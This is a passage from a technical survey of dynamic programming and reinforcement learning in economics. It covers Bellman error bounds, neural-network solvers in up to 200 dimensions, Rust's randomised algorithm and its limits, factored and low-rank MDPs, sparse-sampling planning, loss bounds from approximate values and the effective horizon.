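If every value is too high by 100, the Bellman error is only 100(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99. When the Bellman error is checked at every state, the largest value error is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest Bellman error. A more patient agent, with γ closer to 1, therefore needs a smaller Bellman error to guarantee the same accuracy.

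If the check leaves out some states or actions, there is no such limit. Rawat shows this with the two-state bus engine, whose mileage is either low or high. The owner's best policy is to replace the engine only at high mileage. The discount factor is 0.9, and the data contain every combination of mileage and action except replacement at high mileage. Suppose the approximate value of the missing combination is 10 too high.

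Keeping a high-mileage engine leads to the missing combination one period later, so the equation for keeping it still holds if the value of doing so is 0.9 × 10 = 9 too high. A low-mileage engine that is kept has an even chance of reaching high mileage, and the equation for keeping it holds if that value is 8.18 too high. Replacing a low-mileage engine leads back to low mileage, so the value of replacing it can be 7.36 too high. All three observed equations then hold to within rounding, even though the true values are only between 4.1 and 5.3.

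The owner would still make the right choices with these inflated values, because they don't change the ranking of the actions. If the missing value were 10 too low instead, the equations would still hold, but keeping the high-mileage engine would appear to be worth −4.9 and replacing it −5.7, so the owner would never replace it.

Rawat found the same problem when training networks on the Brock–Mirman model. The data came from 2,000 steps under the best policy and covered only 11 of the 4,795 feasible combinations of state and action. One training method reduced the Bellman error on these data to 0.00014 and another left it at 0.21, but their average value errors were almost the same, at 7.38 and 7.31. The policies based on these values chose the same action as the best policy in only 6% to 8% of states.

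An economist who has the model has an advantage over Rawat's networks, because a computer can check the equations at any state and for any action. But the published checks may cover only the states on a simulated path, or a narrow slice through the state space.

### Recent results in up to 200 dimensions

Peng and Guo (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility*, extend neural-network methods to a wider class of preferences. With recursive utility, the Bellman equation uses a certainty equivalent instead of the expected next value. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed value that the agent would accept in place of the gamble. A cautious agent might value an even chance of 1 or 3 at 1.5, although the average is 2.

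This makes random sampling harder, because a program that draws one outcome at a time gets a value of 1 or 3, and these average 2 instead of the certainty equivalent of 1.5. Peng and Guo train a separate network to predict the certainty equivalent of each action in each state. A second network uses these predictions to choose actions, and in most versions a third learns the values. The program only has to simulate the next state, so the method also works for models whose equations economists cannot differentiate.

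The table sets their results beside those in Scheidegger's script for two larger models. Only the first three tests had a known exact solution.

| Model | State variables | Exact solution known | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with quadratic costs, 4 controls (Peng and Guo) | 8 | Yes | Value within 10⁻³ |
| Linear system with quadratic costs, 50 controls (Peng and Guo) | 100 | Yes | Value within 10⁻⁴ |
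| Growth under model uncertainty, special case (Peng and Guo) | 2 | Yes | Value mostly within about 10⁻⁴ |
| Growth with changing volatility (Peng and Guo) | 3 | No | Bellman error below 10⁻⁴, Euler error below 10⁻³ |
| Portfolio choice (Peng and Guo) | 6 | No | Equation errors mostly below 10⁻⁴ |
| Economy with 56 generations (Scheidegger) | 113 | No | Average Euler error of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| Economy with 100 countries (Scheidegger) | 200 | No | Euler errors below 10⁻³ |

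These methods solve models too large for any full grid, which would need about 10³⁰ nodes for 100 variables and 10⁶⁰ for 200, even with only two points per variable. They need only a moderate amount of computing. The 56-generation model uses a network with about 1.5 million parameters that must satisfy 221 equations at each state, and training takes several hours on a graphics processor. A smaller teaching version runs in a few minutes on an ordinary processor, but its errors are still too large for research. Scheidegger also reports that another method, which combines value iteration with statistical interpolation, has handled 500 state variables. This method first looks for a few combinations of the variables that account for most of the variation in the values.

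The test with 100 states and 50 controls is easier than its size suggests. Its system is linear and its costs are quadratic, so the value function is a quadratic formula with about 5,000 coefficients, and the best action is a linear function of the state. Standard matrix methods find both exactly in polynomial time. The test does show that the networks can find a good solution for 50 simultaneous decisions without its form being specified in advance. However, Peng and Guo measured the error while varying only one state variable and holding the other 99 at their steady-state values.

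In the two-variable special case, where the best policy is again to save a fixed share of output, the networks were generally more accurate than value iteration on a grid, whose value errors were typically between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. But all three tests with a known solution have policies that a short formula can express. When a model's policy is complicated, economists can judge the solution only by equation errors. Peng and Guo's Euler errors are fairly strong evidence in those cases, because their method does not train on the Euler equation. In Scheidegger's two models, the networks train on the same equations that are used to test them, so the test has to use new states.

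### Moll's objection to rational expectations

Benjamin Moll, a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics, criticises these models in a 2024 essay, *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, for assuming that households have rational expectations about prices. This means that their forecasts agree with the probabilities the model itself generates. When households differ and shocks affect the whole economy, such a household has to forecast prices by forecasting the entire distribution of wealth. Moll considers this unrealistic and thinks it is also why the models are so hard to compute.

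Krusell and Smith's result offers a partial defence, since their households need to follow only one number, the mean. But the households must also know the right values of A and B, which economists find only by solving and simulating the whole economy about 20 times. The defence is weaker still in models where the mean is not enough. Milton Friedman argued that firms behave as if they had done the calculation, and one could make the same argument about people. Surveys of what people expect can test part of this claim about behaviour.

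Moll wants a replacement that is easy to compute and consistent with evidence about people's expectations. It should also withstand at least part of the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change how they forecast when government policy changes, so a model that keeps their forecasting rules fixed can mispredict the effects of a new policy.

He discusses three alternatives. The first takes households' price forecasts from surveys and computes the prices that balance supply and demand in each period given those forecasts. The second is least-squares learning, in which households estimate a simple forecasting rule from past data and update it as new data arrive. The third is reinforcement learning, in which households learn from experience which actions pay off. In all three, a household's problem can depend only on its own situation and a few prices, so its Bellman equation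 doesn't include the distribution of wealth. The economist still has to track the distribution to compute prices, but needs only a simulation to do so.

The predictions then depend on how people learn. Suppose farmers decide how much to plant according to the price they expect, and the resulting price is 100 minus 1.5 times the expected price. With rational expectations, the expected and actual prices are both 40. If last year's price was 44 and farmers always expect the previous year's price, the next prices are 34, 49 and 26.5, moving further from 40 each year. If they expect the average of all past prices instead, the next prices are 34, 41.5 and about 40.3, and prices settle at 40. An economist who gives up rational expectations therefore needs evidence about which rule people use and how quickly they abandon a rule that keeps failing.

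## Which kinds of structure remove the curse of dimensionality

Economists can solve models with a hundred variables because those models are much easier than the hardest problem of the same size. The three views differ first on whether real problems in general are also much easier than the hardest ones. Chow and Tsitsiklis's lower bound applies to the hardest problem in a very wide class. It may not apply to problems with more structure, and for several kinds of structure mathematicians have worked out how much computation is still needed.

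### The bus fleet again

Rawat's figure of 27 million years for one sweep of the five-bus fleet assumes that any of the 164 billion joint states can follow any other. Suppose instead that each bus can reach only three mileage bins in a month. The five buses together then have 3⁵ = 243 possible next states for each of the 32 joint actions, and a sweep takes

$$175^5 \times 32 \times 243 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{15} \text{ operations}$$

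At a billion operations a second, that takes about 15 days. A thousand processors could divide the states among themselves and finish in about 21 minutes, whereas the original sweep would still take them 27,000 years.

The curse is now weaker but still present. Each further bus multiplies the work by 175 × 2 × 3 = 1,050 instead of 61,250, so a sweep for six buses takes about 42 years on one processor. If the buses are identical, the owner can reduce the work further by ignoring which bus is which. A fleet with mileages 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 then counts as one state, whichever bus has which mileage. This leaves about 1.4 billion states for five buses, and a sweep takes about three hours.

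Independence removes the curse completely. If the owner can plan for each bus separately, as the car rental firm does with its vehicles, a sweep takes 5 × 175 × 175 × 2 = 306,250 operations, which take about 0.3 milliseconds. With only three reachable bins per bus, a sweep takes 5,250 operations, or about five microseconds. Adding a sixth bus increases the work by a fifth. But if the buses share just one workshop with room for two, an exact sweep again takes hours or days.

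### Sampling states instead of covering them with a grid

The fleet's owner can see its structure in the description of the problem. Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, looked for a method that would need much less. His algorithm draws N states at random from the whole state space and keeps them fixed. It then runs value iteration on those states alone, using what he called a random Bellman operator:

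$$\hat V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(s_k \mid s,a)\, \hat V(s_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(s_k \mid s,a)} \,\right]$$

The fraction replaces the expected value of the next state. It is an average of the values at the sampled states, weighted by how likely each state is to come next. One sweep takes about N² operations for each action, however many variables there are.

The same formula gives the value of any state outside the sample, so the program never has to fit a surface through the sampled values. Fitting a general function of many variables suffers from the curse even when the algorithm can use random numbers. Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin published encouraging results with a different sampling method in 1994, but Rust points out that their method does not break the curse because it includes a fitting step.

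He proved that his own method removes the curse for problems with a finite list of actions and with rewards and transition densities that change gradually. To keep the expected value of the largest error below ε, N needs to grow only as d²/ε², where d is the number of variables, so the work grows as d⁴/ε⁴. Going from five variables to ten multiplies the bound on the work by 16. On a grid with ten points per variable, the same change would multiply the work of a full sweep by 10¹⁰.

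However, the bound grows rapidly as the agent becomes more patient. It contains the factor 1/(1−γ)⁸, so moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by 100 million. It also contains the fourth power of a number that limits how high and how steep the transition density can be. Rust assumed that this number stays the same as variables are added, or grows no faster than a polynomial in d. This assumption excludes most problems.

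### Why the method needs variables that behave like noise

Suppose each variable's next value is equally likely to fall anywhere in one half of its range, and the present state determines which half. With one variable, half of the sampled states are possible next states. With 100 variables, only about one in 10³⁰ is, so the sample will almost certainly contain no possible next states to include in the weighted average. Rust called this the needle in the haystack problem.

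*A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"* (Bray, 2022) shows how much a limit on the density rules out. In the example, all the probability is in a 2¹⁰⁰th part of the space, so the density there is 2¹⁰⁰ times as high as it would be if every state were equally likely. If the density can be at most d⁴ times that uniform level, for example, where d is the number of variables, then only about log₂(d⁴) variables can depend on the past as they do in the example. That is 27 variables out of 100, 40 out of 1,000 and 53 out of 10,000. Each of the others must be equally likely to take any value, whatever the agent does.

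Bray's proof covers every form of dependence. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a distribution is from uniform. The divergences of the separate variables add up to that of the whole state, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the density's peak. If the peak is polynomial in d, its logarithm grows only as log d. Since this limits the total across all d variables, nearly all of them must have a divergence close to zero. Replacing any one of these with pure noise would hardly change the value function.

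The bus fleet problem is outside the class. Only 243 of its 164 billion states can follow a given state under a given action, so about one random sample in 675 million would be a possible next state. Having so few possible next states cut the time for an exact sweep from millions of years to 15 days, but it also makes Rust's method useless for this problem.

Bray (2021), in *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density*, proved that sampling more often from the states that matter only changes the form of the restriction. Nearly all variables must then follow the chosen sampling distribution, whatever the present state and action. This is consistent with a 2021 test by Kristensen and colleagues, cited by Bray, in which the variance of Rust's method rose dramatically with the number of variables.

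These results apply to one algorithm, not to randomisation in general. A program can simulate next states from the agent's current state, so that every sample is a possible next state. It must then estimate the values of those states, either by simulating further ahead, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of steps, or by fitting a function to values it has already estimated. Most modern systems use a neural network as this function.

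### Networks of moderate size that solve the Bellman equation

Fitting a network can succeed only if a network of manageable size is close to the true values. Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse (2025), in *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes*, proved that one exists for a broad class of problems. Their network takes the d state variables as input and returns an action value for each action, which is the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. For an error of ε, it needs at most

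$$c\, d^{\,c}\, \varepsilon^{-c}$$

parameters, where c is a constant that does not depend on d or ε.

The theorem assumes a finite list of actions and bounded rewards that change gradually with the state. It also assumes that networks of polynomial size can approximate the reward function and the transition function, which gives the next state from the present state and a random shock. The theorem shows that if a world is simple to describe in this sense, its optimal values are simple too. This is not obvious, because the optimal values depend on everything that may happen later.

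The most restrictive condition limits how fast differences between states grow. If two states receive the same action and the same random shock, the distance between them may grow by a factor of at most η per step, where η must be less than 1/γ. (Jentzen and colleagues write δ for the discount factor.) After k steps, a difference of 1 may have grown to ηᵏ, but discounting reduces its effect on value to (γη)ᵏ. If γη is less than 1, these effects have a finite sum and nearby states have similar values. Otherwise the sum may be infinite, and nearby states may have very different values.

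Even a simple problem with one variable and no choice of action can have a fractal value function. Suppose the state x lies between 0 and 1, and the reward is x. The next state is 2x if x is below one half and 2 − 2x if it is above, so each step doubles small differences. At γ = 0.4, the value function is never steeper than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. At γ = 0.9, it is a fractal, with new corners at every scale and no well-defined slope anywhere. *Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar construction by Dong and colleagues, in which the transitions and rewards consist of simple pieces. Its optimal values are fractals that no neural network of polynomial width can approximate.

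The theorem allows very little stretching when the agent is patient. The limit on η is 1.11 at γ = 0.9, 1.01 at γ = 0.99 and 1.001 at γ = 0.999. If differences grow by 5% a step, the theorem covers an agent with γ = 0.9 but not one with γ = 0.99. The balanced broom from an earlier section, whose lean doubles at every step, violates the condition at any γ of 0.5 or more, even though a good agent keeps it upright. This is because the condition compares two states under the same action and so ignores any correction the agent makes. Sudden jumps violate the condition at every discount factor. For example, a cup near the edge of a table stays put, while a cup a millimetre further out falls.

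Problems that violate the condition are not always hard. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a small network exists for them, but one may. For example, with quadratic costs, the broom's value function is a simple quadratic, however patient the agent is.

Its guarantee also limits only the average error, measured as the root mean squared error over any distribution of states chosen in advance. A network that is exact in 9,999 states out of 10,000 and wrong by 10 in the last has an error of 0.1 by this measure. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value is likely to steer towards the states whose values the network overestimates.

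The theorem proves only that a suitable network exists. Jentzen and colleagues start from a method that estimates values by repeated random sampling, and they construct a network that carries out the same computation. The proof does not involve training, so it does not show whether the usual method of adjusting parameters step by step would find such a network. The theorem also does not give a value for c. If c were 10, the bound for 100 variables and an error of 0.1 would be 10³¹ parameters.

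### Low-rank problems

Other results do cover learning, and they state its price. One line of work assumes that the world has few kinds of consequences, even if it has an enormous number of states. Suppose that every action in every state leads to some mixture of the same five probability distributions over next states. The expected next value is then

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \phi_i(s,a)\, m_i$$

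where φᵢ(s,a) is the share of distribution i in the mixture and mᵢ is the average value under that distribution. If the agent knows the shares and the rewards, it has to find only five numbers, whether there are a thousand states or 10¹⁰⁰. The number of distributions, five in this case, is the rank of the problem.

Du and colleagues generalised this idea to bilinear classes. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each a complete guess at the world or at its values, and one of them must be correct. In a bilinear class, the average Bellman error of a hypothesis can be calculated by multiplying two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. One list depends on the policy that collected the data and the other on the hypothesis being tested, so data from one policy can test every hypothesis at once.

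The algorithm acts on the most optimistic hypothesis that fits the data so far, collects new data and discards the hypotheses that don't fit it. A wrong hypothesis can remain if its errors show up only in situations the data do not cover. But with lists of d numbers, roughly d rounds of data are enough to cover every direction in which a hypothesis could be wrong.

The number of trajectories (complete runs through the task) needed then depends on the rank instead of the number of states, but it grows as d²H⁷/ε², where d is now the rank and H is the number of steps in the task. The table gives Rawat's figures for a million hypotheses and a 5% chance of failure, with the unknown constant in the bound set to one. The last column assumes a simulator that runs a billion trajectories a second.

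| Rank | Steps | Allowed error | Trajectories | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 7 days |
| 10 | 24 | 0.1 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 70 years |
| 10 | 24 | 0.05 | 9.8 × 10¹⁸ | 310 years |
| 20 | 50 | 0.1 | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 73,000 years |

The requirement grows with at least the seventh power of the number of steps, so doubling the steps multiplies it by at least 128. These figures are upper bounds, so a real problem may need far fewer trajectories. They also leave out computation. In each round the algorithm must search the whole set of hypotheses for the most optimistic one not yet ruled out, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for a set as rich as all neural networks of a given size.

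### Smooth value functions

Sparse grids exploit smoothness, which also helps learning. Rawat presents a 2022 theorem by Liu and colleagues about an agent that learns action values with a deep network and explores by sometimes acting at random. The theorem assumes that putting any guess at the values into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation produces a function with smoothness α, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. Under the usual way of measuring smoothness, α must be greater than a quarter of the number of variables, so two derivatives are too few for ten variables and eight are too few for fifty.

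The theorem limits the agent's total shortfall from the best policy over all its attempts at the task. When rewards are frequent and informative, the bound on the average shortfall per attempt falls tenfold only if the number of attempts rises by a factor of

$$10^{\,3 + 3d/(2\alpha)}$$

leaving logarithmic terms aside.

| Variables | Factor with α = 2 | Factor with α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,600 | 1,500 |
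| 5 | 5.6 million | 8,700 |
| 10 | No guarantee | 75,000 |
| 20 | No guarantee | 5.6 million |
| 50 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The number of variables is still in the exponent, so smoothness slows the exponential growth without stopping it. With α = 8, each additional variable multiplies the factor by about 1.5. The growth stops only if smoothness increases in step with the number of variables, and there is no reason to expect problems with more variables to be smoother.

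### Factored transitions

In many large systems, each part responds directly to only a few others. A warehouse's stock next week, for example, depends only on its own stock, its suppliers and its customers. An MDP is factored if the next value of each variable depends only on the action and the current values of a few variables. The data needed to learn such a system depend on the sum of the sizes of its parts instead of their product (*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, 2024).

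Rawat calculates the number of samples needed for a system with two actions and 100 components, each with ten possible conditions. The whole system has 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of state and action. If each component depends on three others, a table of 2 × 10³ = 2,000 entries can record its behaviour, and the 100 tables have 200,000 entries in total. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the number of samples needed is about 2 × 10¹⁰, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁰⁵ without the factored structure, leaving out constants and logarithms.

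An agent that has learned how a system works must still work out what to do. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) presents two algorithms that learn quickly when the agent knows which variables influence which, but both still need a way to find a good plan for the factored model they learn. This can be hard because influence spreads. Suppose the 100 components form a ring, and each depends on itself and its two neighbours. A component's condition ten steps from now depends on 21 present components, which have 10²¹ joint conditions, and after 50 steps it depends on all 100. The value function therefore need not split into small parts even though the transitions do. Du and colleagues note that in the worst case, algorithms that learn values without learning a model need exponentially many samples in factored problems. The queueing networks of an earlier section are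 also made of parts that interact locally, and exact scheduling still takes exponential time on some of them.

Real systems seldom factor exactly, so an engineer may have to ignore weak links. This introduces an error that more data cannot remove. In the theorem that Rawat takes from the work on approximate factorisation, the limit on accuracy is

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_R$$

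where Δ_P measures how far the factored transition probabilities are from the true ones, and Δ_R does the same for rewards. Suppose the rewards factor exactly and Δ_P is 0.0001. The guaranteed accuracy is then no better than 0.009 at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 at γ = 0.99. To get back to 0.01 at γ = 0.99, the engineer would have to restore enough links to reduce Δ_P to about one in a million. A simplification that does no harm in a short-term plan can therefore ruin a long-term one.

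### Why simple optimal values are not enough

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that planning can be hard even when the optimal values have a simple form. They give the planner d features for every state and action, and guarantee that the optimal action value is exactly a weighted sum of those features. The planner only has to find the d weights, and it can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state.

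The simulator returns only an immediate reward and a next state. If it returned optimal action values, d well-chosen queries would be enough, because they would give d linear equations in d unknowns. To find an optimal value from a reward and a next state, the planner needs a good policy for the steps that follow, which it doesn't have yet. Weisz and colleagues proved that, on some problems, the number of queries any reliable planner needs grows exponentially with the number of features or with the number of steps, whichever gives the smaller figure.

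The construction relies on how many widely separated directions fit in a high-dimensional space. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but in 1,000 dimensions there are at least 37 trillion directions that all differ by 60 degrees or more. In each state, the available actions are a huge set of such directions, and the best action is the one that the hidden weights point along. All the others have nearly equal values, so trying one of them reveals almost nothing about which action is best.

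The planner cannot avoid this problem by studying the end of the task, where the rewards are, because the advantage of the best action shrinks at every step along the way. If it halved at each of 30 steps, it would end at about a billionth of its original size, and detecting it among random rewards would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples.

The network theorem of Jentzen and colleagues guarantees that a network with a moderate number of parameters exists, but this result shows that such a guarantee does not by itself mean the parameters can be found quickly. Here a formula with only d weights is certain to exist and the planner knows its form, yet finding the weights can still take exponentially long.

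Small changes to the assumptions make the problem tractable again:

- If nothing in the problem is random, Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that a planner can learn the weights while choosing a suboptimal action in at most d attempts.
- If the task is short, an ordinary least-squares method works. Its bound for ten features and an error of 0.1 is about 2 × 10⁸ queries for three steps, but 10¹⁸ for ten.
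- If the value of each state is also a weighted sum of known features, Du and colleagues showed that a polynomial number of samples is enough. The Bellman equation normally contains a maximum over actions, which makes it non-linear. When state values are linear too, each observed transition gives a linear equation in the unknown weights.

A planner can also succeed if the features fit the values of every policy, not just the best one, but errors in the fit limit how good a policy it can find efficiently. RL Theory's lecture notes *Limits of query-efficient planning* consider d features that fit all these values to within ε. A polynomial number of queries then gives a policy whose shortfall is at most about √d × ε, multiplied by a factor that depends on the horizon. Getting the shortfall well below √d × ε can take exponentially many queries. With 10,000 features accurate to 0.001, for example,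 √d × ε is 0.1, and the lower bound for a shortfall of 0.002 is on the order of 10³⁴ queries, even though 0.002 is twice the error in the features.

The proof for problems with few actions uses a tree of choices with a reward at the end of a single path. With two actions and 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ paths, and every wrong one looks the same. Guessing a password is a real task of this kind, since a guess with one wrong character earns no more than a guess with ten. In most other tasks, a planner can see partial success, such as whether the foundations of a half-built bridge hold, and use it to improve.

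It is hard to establish how far any of these theorems applies to a real agent, because some of their conditions are much harder to check than others. The owner of the buses can see from the accounts whether they share costs, and an engineer can trace which parts of a power grid are connected. But checking that the optimal values are smooth, or linear in some set of features, requires knowing those values, and an agent that already knew them wouldn't need the theorem.

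## How effort and error grow with the planning horizon

A complete policy lists an action for every state, so, as RL Theory points out, writing it down takes at least as many operations as there are states. Five buses have 164 billion joint states, but their owner needs a decision only for this month's state and, next month, for whichever state follows. An agent that plans only from its current state doesn't have to cover the whole state space, but its computation grows with how far ahead it looks.

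### Planning from the current state

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, presented an algorithm whose running time does not depend on the number of states. It needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. To choose an action, the algorithm works as follows:

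1. From the current state, it tries each of the k actions C times in the simulator and keeps the resulting states.
2. It does the same from each of those states, and continues until the tree is H steps deep.
3. It gives every state at the bottom of the tree a value of zero.
4. Working back up, it values each action at its reward plus γ times the average value of its C next states, and each state at the value of its best action.

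The agent takes the best action at the top of the tree, sees which state follows, and builds a new tree from there.

Every extra step multiplies the size of the tree by kC, so the algorithm makes about (kC)ᴴ simulator calls for each decision. The table shows this for two actions and ten samples of each.

| Steps ahead | Simulator calls | Time at a billion calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20⁵ = 3.2 million | 3 milliseconds |
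| 10 | 20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³ | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 20²⁰ ≈ 10²⁶ | 3.3 billion years |

For the five buses, with 32 joint actions, looking three months ahead takes 320³ calls, or about 0.03 seconds. Looking six months ahead takes 12 days, roughly as long as one exact sweep when each bus can reach only three mileage bins. Adding a sixth bus would multiply the time for the three-month search by eight and the time for the exact sweep by 1,050.

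The algorithm uses its samples only to estimate the average value of the next state. As with Rust's random sampling, the error of that estimate does not depend on the number of possible states, so ten samples can be useful even though they reveal very little about which of billions of states might come next. Discounting also limits how much error accumulates across levels. If sampling adds an error of λ at each level and the values one level down are wrong by α, the new values are wrong by at most γ(λ + α). With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the total sampling error can never exceed 0.9, however deep the tree.

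Guaranteeing accuracy takes far more computation than these examples suggest. For two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a shortfall of at most 0.1, the theorem's formulas require a tree 101 steps deep with about 9 × 10¹² samples per action, which comes to more than 10¹³⁰⁰ simulator calls. The constants in those formulas are loose, but Kearns and colleagues proved that any planner with only a simulator still needs on the order of 2ᴴ calls on some problem, where H is the number of steps after which a reward of 1 is discounted to ε. The proof uses a problem with one reward hidden at the end of a tree of choices, like the password in the previous section. For ε = 0.1, H is 22 at γ = 0.9, which gives about 4 million paths. At γ = 0.99, H is 229, which gives about 10⁶⁹ paths.

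Kearns and colleagues also describe ways to reduce the computation. Discounting makes errors deep in the tree matter less, so the program can take fewer samples there, which reduces the running time to about its square root. The program can also merge copies of the same state, so that no level has more nodes than the number of states the agent can reach. If actions have no random effects, one sample of each is enough, and a 20-step tree with two actions has only about a million paths. In general, though, the running time still grows exponentially with the horizon.

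### Ending the search with a learned value

Zero is a crude estimate of the value of the states at the bottom of the tree. A program that has learned an approximate value function can use that instead, and each level of the tree shrinks the worst-case error by a factor of γ, as a sweep of value iteration does. Suppose γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Values can then be as high as 10, so an estimate of zero can be off by 10, and reducing that error below 1 takes 22 levels. If the learned estimates are never off by more than 2, seven levels are enough. With two actions per state and ten samples per action, this reduces the search from about 4 × 10²⁸ calls to about 1.3 billion.

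Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, saves more effort by searching unevenly. On each pass, the program follows moves that have scored well so far or that it has seldom tried, until it reaches a position not yet in the search tree. It adds the position to the tree, a neural network estimates the position's value, and the program updates its averages for every move on the path with this estimate. The network's output also guides which moves the program tries first. After many passes, the program plays the move it has tried most often. It looks far ahead along a few promising lines and abandons most others early, so it can miss a winning line whose first moves the network rates poorly.

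### What an error in the values costs

An agent that relies on estimated values will sometimes choose the wrong action. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, limited the damage for an agent that looks one step ahead and takes the action that seems best. If every estimate is within ε of the true optimal value, then in every state

$$\text{optimality gap} \le \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

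The derivation of this bound starts from the state where the agent loses most, with the loss written as L. The agent's discounted estimate of what follows an action is wrong by at most γε. If it overrates a bad action and underrates the best one by that much each, it can choose an action that is worse by 2γε. From the next state it can lose at most L again, discounted to γL. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

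The bound is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99. The loss can be this large, as in this example of a leaking tap. Suppose the leak costs 1.98 a day, closing the tap is free, and γ = 0.99. The true value is zero whether the tap is open or closed, since the owner can close it at once. But suppose the owner estimates the value as 1 when the tap is open and −1 when it is closed. Leaving it open then seems to be worth −1.98 + 0.99 = −0.99, and closing it also seems to be worth −0.99. If the owner breaks the tie by leaving the tap open every day, the total discounted loss is 198, which equals the bound because each estimate is off by 1.

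Searching deeper reduces the bound, but not by much for a patient agent. A full ten-step search lowers it from 18ε to about 7ε at γ = 0.9, but only from 198ε to 181ε at γ = 0.99. Singh and Yee also note that nobody can calculate ε without knowing the true values. The largest Bellman error can replace it, but this multiplies the bound by another 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is then 19,800 times that error.

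Losses are usually much smaller than the bound in practice, because the worst case needs errors that favour the wrong action at every step. Errors that raise or lower all the values by the same amount do no harm. In the machine replacement problem, the bound allows a loss of about 960 after three sweeps of value iteration, although the policy is already optimal. The bound also depends on the error in the worst state, even if the agent never goes there. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, studied methods that give one value to a whole group of states. He found that the guarantees improve when the fit gives more weight to states that a suitable policy visits often.

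However, an agent can have a small loss and still fail at its task. Singh and Yee give the example of a task whose only aim is to reach a goal. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and is 50 steps away, its discounted value at γ = 0.9 is only 0.005, so an agent that never reaches it has a loss of only that amount.

### Three ways to shorten the horizon

Engineers often use model predictive control, in which an agent plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. In the earlier example, 1,000 decisions with a five-step search for each take 3.2 billion simulator calls, whereas a single search 1,000 steps deep would take 20¹⁰⁰⁰. Replanning also lets the agent correct for chance events, as the person balancing the broom does. But the agent ignores everything beyond the steps it plans. An owner who plans only two periods ahead, for example, never replaces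 a worn machine, because a new one takes longer than that to pay for itself.

An agent can also plan in larger units, such as subgoals or actions that last many steps. With two actions and no randomness, a 100-step task has about 10³⁰ possible paths. If the agent knows ten points along a good route, spaced ten steps apart, it needs to search only 1,024 paths to reach each point from the one before, or 10,240 in all. The hard part is finding good subgoals. Such shortcuts are usually called *horizon reduction* in reinforcement learning. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that they can destroy the information needed to identify the best behaviour. For example, an agent that must repeat each action for ten steps can't represent a plan that changes direction after five, however much data it has.

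Some problems need little look-ahead. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) examined 155 problems with no randomness, taken from Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds. The problems lasted between 10 and 200 steps and had up to tens of millions of states. The researchers listed every state and calculated what each action would be worth if the agent acted at random from then on. In 104 of the 155 problems, always taking the action with the highest such value was optimal. PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 problems, but in only 15 of the other 51.

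Random play is informative when each good action improves the final result a little, even if the reward arrives only at the end. It reveals almost nothing if a single exact sequence of actions earns the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure of difficulty with a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with m rounds of random play, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With A actions and T steps in the task, it needs

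$$T^2 A^{H} \text{ simulated steps, where } H = k + \log_A m$$

"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" calls H the effective horizon, but "required look-ahead" is a better name here because H is a different quantity from 1/(1−γ). For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. The formula gives about 2 × 10⁸ steps, compared with a worst case of about 10²⁵. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

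Across the problems that PPO solved, this measure had a correlation of 0.81 with what PPO actually needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. Its typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 31, compared with 7 × 10¹⁰ for the worst-case formula. This is good evidence that the benchmarks on which deep reinforcement learning succeeds are much easier than their length suggests. The evidence is weaker for problems outside those benchmarks, because all the problems tested were deterministic and most were short. The measure also does not account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

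### Learning from a billion recorded steps

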